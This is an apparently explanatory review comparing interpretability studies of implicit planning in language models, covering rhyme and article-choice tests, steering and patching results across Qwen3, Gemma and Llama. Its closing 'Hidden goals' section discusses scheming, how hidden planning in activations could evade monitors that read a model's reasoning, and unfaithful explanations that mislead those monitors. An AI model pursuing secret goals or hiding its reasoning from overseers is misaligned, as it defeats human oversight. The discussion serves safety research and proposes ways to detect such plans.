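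The researchers then gave the 24 labelled tasks to the base model. It solved all 11 tasks on which the instruction-tuned model had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which that model had planned. If the labels were unrelated to the base model's success, all six failures would fall among the planned tasks only about 1% of the time. However, the planned tasks may have been harder, so the base model may have failed them for reasons other than an inability to plan.

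The base model often did plan, but sometimes for the wrong thing. One task asks for the $n$th tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with $n$ layers, which is $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. Both versions had features for the "2" in this formula, but the base model also had features for a minus sign and wrote $1+2(n-1)$. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct formula. In the largest-number task, the base model had features for "max" but none for sorting, so suppression could not uncover a better target.

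Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning helps a model select a good target but does not create the ability to plan. The tetrahedral example supports this well, though they studied only a few cases this closely.

### Plans that a feature search can miss

Both methods work only if the sparse decomposition has a recognisable feature for the target. If a model spreads a planned word over many features, or if the word falls within the reconstruction error, the search will find nothing. Hanna and Ameisen could not tell whether Qwen3 lacks clear representations of the larger numbers or the transcoders had missed them. The search can also return false positives. Nainani and colleagues found features that met both criteria even though only one of each feature's top ten tokens was a future token and the others were unrelated to the task.

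A search that starts from the finished text will also miss words that the model planned but did not write, such as "habit" in Haiku's case.

A test that looks for future tokens has particular trouble detecting plans for a sound. The Qwen3 features for the vowel and final consonant of "laid" do not point to that word, and the feature Maar and colleagues used in Gemma2 9B represents the whole "-ight" family. On the carrot couplet, Gemma-2-2B could therefore have represented the sound of "grab it" in a form the test doesn't detect.

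Jacopin searched more broadly, counting every active feature that promoted at least two words of the expected rhyme family or closely matched the target word. In Gemma 2 2B, such features made up 0.00% of those active at the newlines and 0.28% of those active at positions within a line. Across seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, the newline rate was higher than the within-line rate in three, by less than 0.1 percentage points. These results give little evidence of a rhyme plan at the newline, but each combination used only one prompt, and the count would again miss a feature that promotes no complete rhyme words.

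The choice of transcoder can matter as much as the model. For one rhyme in Qwen3-0.6B, the best intervention raised the target word's probability to 0.9% with one transcoder and to 0.00015% with another. Jacopin also found that, in all seven combinations, the features chosen for suppression were inactive at the position where the intervention worked. Suppressing an inactive feature removes nothing the model was using and only pushes the vector in a new direction. Three of Gemma's rhyme features had seemed active there because earlier code read the wrong vector. In the correct vector, their activations were exactly zero.

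To look for a plan that the transcoders could not show, Jacopin patched Gemma 2 2B at the newline without using features, replacing its internal vectors with those from another poem. The two poems were identical up to that point except for the last word of the previous line. Even with every layer replaced, only 11 of 1,260 new lines rhymed with the other poem, compared with 4 without patching. The model rhymed with its own poem in about 28% of lines, so it had some rhyming ability that patching could have redirected. This makes a hidden plan at the newline unlikely in that model, but the test doesn't show what information is present at the last word of the previous line.

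## Why the tests disagree about small models

The four main studies seem to contradict one another. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning universal and report it in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. Nainani and colleagues conclude that planning is "not universal" because Gemma-2-2B improvised its couplet. Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning when Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters wrote couplets. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui found a planning site at the newline in only one of the 14 models they tested.

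Maar and colleagues found weaker planning in smaller models and describe this as consistent with the conclusions of Hanna and Ameisen. The remaining differences are largely because the teams tested different models and counted different things as planning.

### Results for each model

The table covers models for which at least one study reports results by name. In the second and third columns, "yes" means steering or patching at that position often produced the new rhyme. The fourth column shows whether the words before the rhyme made that rhyme more likely. Maar and colleagues tested this with the first line hidden, and Hanna and Ameisen tested it with the first line visible. A dash means the studies report no result for that model by name.

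| Model | Last word changes rhyme | Newline changes rhyme | Earlier words prepare for rhyme | Writes "an" when needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | No | No | No clear sign (visible) | Never |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Rarely | No | No clear sign (visible) | Never |
| Qwen3 4B | Sometimes | No | No clear sign (visible) | Sometimes |
| Qwen3 8B | Yes | No | Yes (hidden), weak sign (visible) | Sometimes |
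| Qwen3 14B | Yes | No | Yes (hidden), weak sign (visible) | Mostly |
| Qwen3 32B | Yes | No | Yes (hidden) | Mostly |
| Gemma-2-2B | – | No | No, in one couplet | – |
| Gemma-2-9B | Yes | Yes | Yes (hidden) | – |
| Gemma-3-1B | Yes, less often in base version | No | Yes (hidden) | – |
| Gemma-3-27B | Yes | Yes | Yes (hidden) | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes, less often in base version | No | Yes (hidden) | – |
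| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | No | Yes (hidden) | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | No | – | – |

The Gemma-2-2B entries come from Jacopin's patching test and from the carrot couplet that Nainani and colleagues analysed. Gemma-2-2B also met their criteria for planning in some programming tasks.

The studies rarely contradict each other directly. Maar and colleagues discuss Qwen3 results only for 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and never mention Gemma-2-2B. Like Maar and colleagues, Hanna and Ameisen examined couplets from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and the two teams disagree only about how far the earlier words prepare for the rhyme. The thresholds of 1 billion and 14 billion parameters come from different tests, the first of Gemma's rhymes and the second of Qwen3's articles.

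### How much evidence counts as planning

Qwen3-8B has received three different verdicts on whether it plans. Maar and colleagues could redirect its rhyme, and when they hid the first line, its second lines still led back to the intended rhyme more often than chance. Their test sets no minimum effect, so this was enough to pass. All 23 of their models beat chance, which is why they call planning universal.

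Hanna and Ameisen agree that the model plans forward. They then tested whether the new rhyme was more likely after a steered line than after the original line. They found only a slight tendency and reported "a lack of strong backward planning". Both conclusions can be right, since a weak effect can still be better than chance.

Ma and Rui asked where the model stores the rhyme. In most of their models, the last word of the first line meets their own definition of a causally active planning site, and they say that Maar and colleagues found planning sites there too. Ma and Rui's result is therefore evidence against a plan at the newline in the other 13 models, but not against planning in general.

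The criteria of Nainani and colleagues are harder to meet. Suppressing a feature must change the next token and at least one other token before the target, and must remove the target altogether. A model that is only slightly more likely to write lines that suit its rhyme could beat chance in a regeneration test and still fail these criteria.

### Planning a sound or a word

The studies also differ in how they treat planning for a sound. Nainani and colleagues inspected the roughly 26,000 features behind "habit" in Gemma-2-2B and found one group that responds to sounds such as "/et/" and another that responds to compulsion, as in "had to grab" and "must". They suggest that the model combines these cues late, when it chooses its last word, and call this improvisation.

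Hanna and Ameisen, by contrast, treated similar sound features in Qwen3 as the most likely form of a plan, and could change the rhyme in the larger models by steering these features. Nainani and colleagues intervened only on features that promote a later token, so they did not test whether steering sound features would also change the rhyme in Gemma-2-2B.

Their autoencoders also covered only the outputs of MLPs. If attention heads move information about the rhyme in Gemma-2-2B, as they do in Gemma-3-27B, a search of MLP features could miss part of the process.

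Planning for a sound also requires less preparation than planning for a word. Suppose that a rhyme family has 17 words and that each has an independent 5% chance of fitting a line written without regard to rhyme. The chance that at least one fits is

$$1-0.95^{17}\approx 58\%$$

A model could therefore store the rhyme sound, leave it unused for most of the line and still find a suitable ending more than half the time. This may be why a model can rhyme fairly well with little backward planning. In the article task, however, a model can't reliably choose between "a" and "an" unless it has already identified the noun.

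### Hiding the first line

Maar and colleagues remove the first line before the model supplies a new ending. Hanna and Ameisen keep the line and, in their main comparison, the steering as well. Neither group runs the other's test, so the effect of this difference is unknown, but a hypothetical example shows that it could be large.

Suppose steering changes the words of a line so that the odds of an -ight ending are five times as high. With the first line hidden, the original line leads to -ight 3% of the time and the steered line 13% of the time, a difference that any reasonable test would detect.

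Now suppose that the first line is visible and the steering stays on. The original line leads to -ight 99% of the time in the 40% of couplets where the steering dominates, and 1% of the time in the other 60%, where the old rhyme dominates. The average is about 40%, and multiplying the odds of -ight by five in every couplet raises it only to about 43%, because most couplets are already close to 0 or 100%. With up to 100 couplets per model, a difference of three percentage points would be easy to miss.

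The argument depends on that split. If every couplet started at 40%, the same preparation would raise the rate to 77%, and Hanna and Ameisen would surely have noticed. They found that the first line strongly influences the rhyme, since models without steering returned to the original rhyme about 60% of the time even after a steered line. But the averages don't show whether individual couplets are as divided as in the example.

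The test with the first line hidden has the opposite weakness, because a line can appear to lead to its rhyme when the two only share a subject. Regenerating the endings of Hanna and Ameisen's steered lines without the first line would show how much of the disagreement comes from that context.

### Differences in steering and in the couplets

The steering methods also differ in how completely they replace the rhyme. Maar and colleagues average over many lines, and in most of their models the steered rhyming rate was close to the normal one. Hanna and Ameisen take the new features from a single couplet and produced an exact new rhyme only about 40% of the time.

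Hanna and Ameisen then compared the steered lines with the originals, apparently including lines where steering had failed. If only 40% of the lines set up the new rhyme, the average difference is 40% of what it would be if all of them did. Comparing the successful lines separately would help, although they might have succeeded partly because their words happened to suit the new rhyme.

The tests also use different prompts. Maar and colleagues have the model continue the couplet as plain text. Hanna and Ameisen ask the model to write only the next line, so the markers that separate a user's message from the reply probably come between the couplet's two lines. A model that stores a rhyme at the line break in ordinary verse might store it elsewhere in a conversation.

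Rhymes also vary in difficulty. Maar and colleagues use rhyme families with many common words, while Hanna and Ameisen's first lines end in whatever word Qwen3-32B chose. One ends in "breath", which has few rhymes other than "death". A model may fail to prepare a rhyme for such a word because it cannot find one at all.

### Size, model family and tuning

Size has a clear effect within Qwen3. Hanna and Ameisen found that larger models are better at rhyming and article choice, and that steering has a stronger effect on them. Ma and Rui found that the effect of patching the last word rises with every increase in size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The agreement is useful because the methods differ: Hanna and Ameisen edited features, while Ma and Rui replaced whole vectors.

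The size at which Qwen3 models begin to rhyme or plan is a poor guide to when models in other families do. When every layer of the last word was patched, Llama-3 1B switched to the new rhyme 59% of the time, compared with 53% for Qwen3-8B. The uncertainty intervals overlap, so the small Llama may not be better, but it scores similarly with about an eighth of the parameters. Llama-3 does not improve further on this measure from 3 to 70 billion parameters.

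Hanna and Ameisen had no transcoders for comparably capable models in other families. They expect some mechanisms to carry over, because the circuits that Gemma-2-2B uses to combine facts look similar to those in the much larger Claude models. However, this similarity in form does not establish the model size at which a circuit appears.

Differences between model families can also come from tokenisation. Qwen3 and Llama-3 encode the comma and line break at the end of a first line as one token, while Gemma-3 encodes them as two. A separate newline token might be a convenient place to store the rhyme. But the smaller Gemma-3 models use the same tokeniser as the larger ones and do not store the rhyme there, so tokenisation cannot be the whole explanation.

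Instruction tuning has no consistent effect. It is associated with higher rhyme scores in Maar and colleagues' models and better choice of verbs in Qwen3, but with slightly worse choice of "an". Tuning therefore seems to help with particular tasks. It probably does not create the ability to plan, since Nainani and colleagues found signs of planning in the base version of Gemma-2-2B too.

The idea that tuning encourages planning is older than these studies. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to write answers that people prefer. Li, Shi and colleagues trained linear probes on layer 28 of Llama 2 7B to predict up to three tokens beyond the next one. When each version wrote its own text, the probes were more accurate for the RLHF version.

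Li and colleagues also collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. The RLHF models reused long phrases in the same order across answers, even when their wording was about as varied overall as that of the base models. The researchers call these patterns "implicit blueprints" and argue that a model has to make its own future text predictable to write a long, coherent answer.

The RLHF model's higher probe accuracy is weak evidence of planning, because predictable text is easier to probe whether or not a model has prepared for it. Li and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to more predictable text. They also found that the base model's hidden states predicted the RLHF model's text better than the RLHF model's hidden states predicted the base model's text. If RLHF had mainly added foresight, one would expect its advantage to depend more on which model's hidden states the probe reads.

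Greater predictability could also raise scores in the rhyme tests. On its own text, the RLHF version gave its most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9, while the base models averaged below 0.7. Suppose "light" is the most likely ending to an unfinished line for both a base model and its tuned version. If the tuned version gives "light" a higher probability, it will regenerate the word more often, even though it has planned the line no better. Maar and colleagues cite Li and colleagues to support the view that tuning boosts planning, but this simpler effect could explain part of their own result.

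### Why planning might grow with size

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn. A model has to represent the target and learn how to prepare for it, and the preparation differs from task to task. Knowing that "accountant" begins with a vowel sound helps a model choose "an", but doesn't help it write a line that leads to "night". A model may therefore learn to plan only after it has run out of easier ways to improve its predictions.

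On this view, a model learns to plan separately for each task. Whether it does so for a given task depends on the model's capacity, how complex and common the task is, and how much planning reduces the training loss. Small models would learn to plan only in the cases where it helps most. This fits the results for Qwen3, whose models become reliable at choosing "is" at 8 billion parameters and "an" at 14 billion, but rarely prepare a whole line.

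Knowing the next word in advance can reduce a model's loss on the choice between "a" and "an" by at most about 0.4 nats on average. In the Wall Street Journal text, "an" makes up about 14% of all uses of the two articles, and a model that knows only this frequency has an average loss of about 0.4 nats per choice. But this choice recurs throughout ordinary text, while rhyming couplets are much less common.

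A second hypothesis is that teacher forcing during pre-training may weaken the pressure to plan, an idea for which Hanna and Ameisen cite Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. Under teacher forcing, a model predicts each token from the correct preceding text, not from its own output. If it wrongly favours "a" before "accountant", it is penalised for the article, but it then receives the correct "an" and can predict the noun without further penalty.

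The same reasoning could explain why forward planning develops before backward planning, though neither paper tests this. When a model trains on a human couplet, the poet has already chosen words that lead to the rhyme. Training rewards the model for storing the sound of the first line, because this helps it predict the last word. Training rewards backward planning less, because it only makes the middle words slightly easier to predict.

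Some reinforcement learning methods train a model on text it has just written. If the model starts a line that cannot end in a rhyme, it loses the reward for the whole couplet. Hanna and Ameisen therefore expect these methods to create more pressure to plan. A fair test would compare one model before and after such training, with the same couplets and equal rhyming ability. Their comparison of base and tuned Qwen3 models cannot settle the question, because instruction tuning also changes the training data.

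### Comparison with Claude 3.5 Haiku

All four studies compare their results with those for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had features for particular words at the newline and adapted its line to fit those words. None of the small models has reliably shown both. Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-14B come closest. The two Gemma models use the newline but respond less to steering towards a single word than towards a rhyme family. In Qwen3-14B, word features preceded the rhyme in a small minority of couplets.

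Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for specific words may become more reliable in larger models, as do Hanna and Ameisen. That is plausible, but size cannot explain all the differences, since Llama-3.1-70B does not use the newline and the smaller Gemma-2-9B does. The researchers who studied Haiku also used a different tool, a cross-layer transcoder, which generally represents activations with fewer active features than the single-layer transcoders available for Qwen3. This may make a planned word easier to recognise.

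Much more capable models have appeared since Anthropic released Haiku in 2024. Couplets written by Haiku or by small open models can't show how far today's frontier systems plan.

### Hidden goals

Hanna and Ameisen's safety concern is scheming, in which a model works towards a secret goal. Earlier researchers, including Meinke and colleagues (2025), induced scheming in experiments and caught it by reading the models' reasoning. This method might not work on a model that could plan well in its activations. Nainani and colleagues also warn that hidden planning could let a model pursue unintended goals or conceal its reasoning, but they add that reliable reasoning may require planning.

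Rhymes and articles support one premise of this argument by showing that a model can hold information about a later word without writing it down and use it to choose earlier words. But in these tests the prompt supplies the goal, the plan lasts for a few tokens, and the model has no reason to hide it. Scheming would require a model to keep a goal of its own through a long task and choose actions that serve it while appearing to do something else, which a model that writes good couplets could be unable to do.

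Unfaithful reasoning is a closer parallel. Maar and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who biased models towards wrong answers and found that the models often wrote explanations justifying those answers. Maar and colleagues interpret this as implicit planning, because the model must already be considering the answer when it writes the explanation. This behaviour matters more for monitoring than planning a rhyme does, because the explanation a monitor would read is misleading. However, the bias comes from the prompt, so the behaviour does not require a secret goal.

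Hanna and Ameisen could not study such cases in Qwen3, because the models with up to 14 billion parameters struggle with the tasks. They found little complex planning. This is only mildly reassuring, because their methods can miss plans that have no recognisable feature, and a failure to prepare for rhymes is little evidence about whether the models plan towards goals that training rewards more strongly.

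Detecting a hidden goal would also require a different starting point, because the rhyme and article tests trace a known word back to its causes, and a hidden goal may never produce one revealing word. Hanna and Ameisen propose starting from a broader action, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion. Researchers would find a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to the action, then trace the features that cause it. This would require transcoders for larger models, few of which are publicly available.
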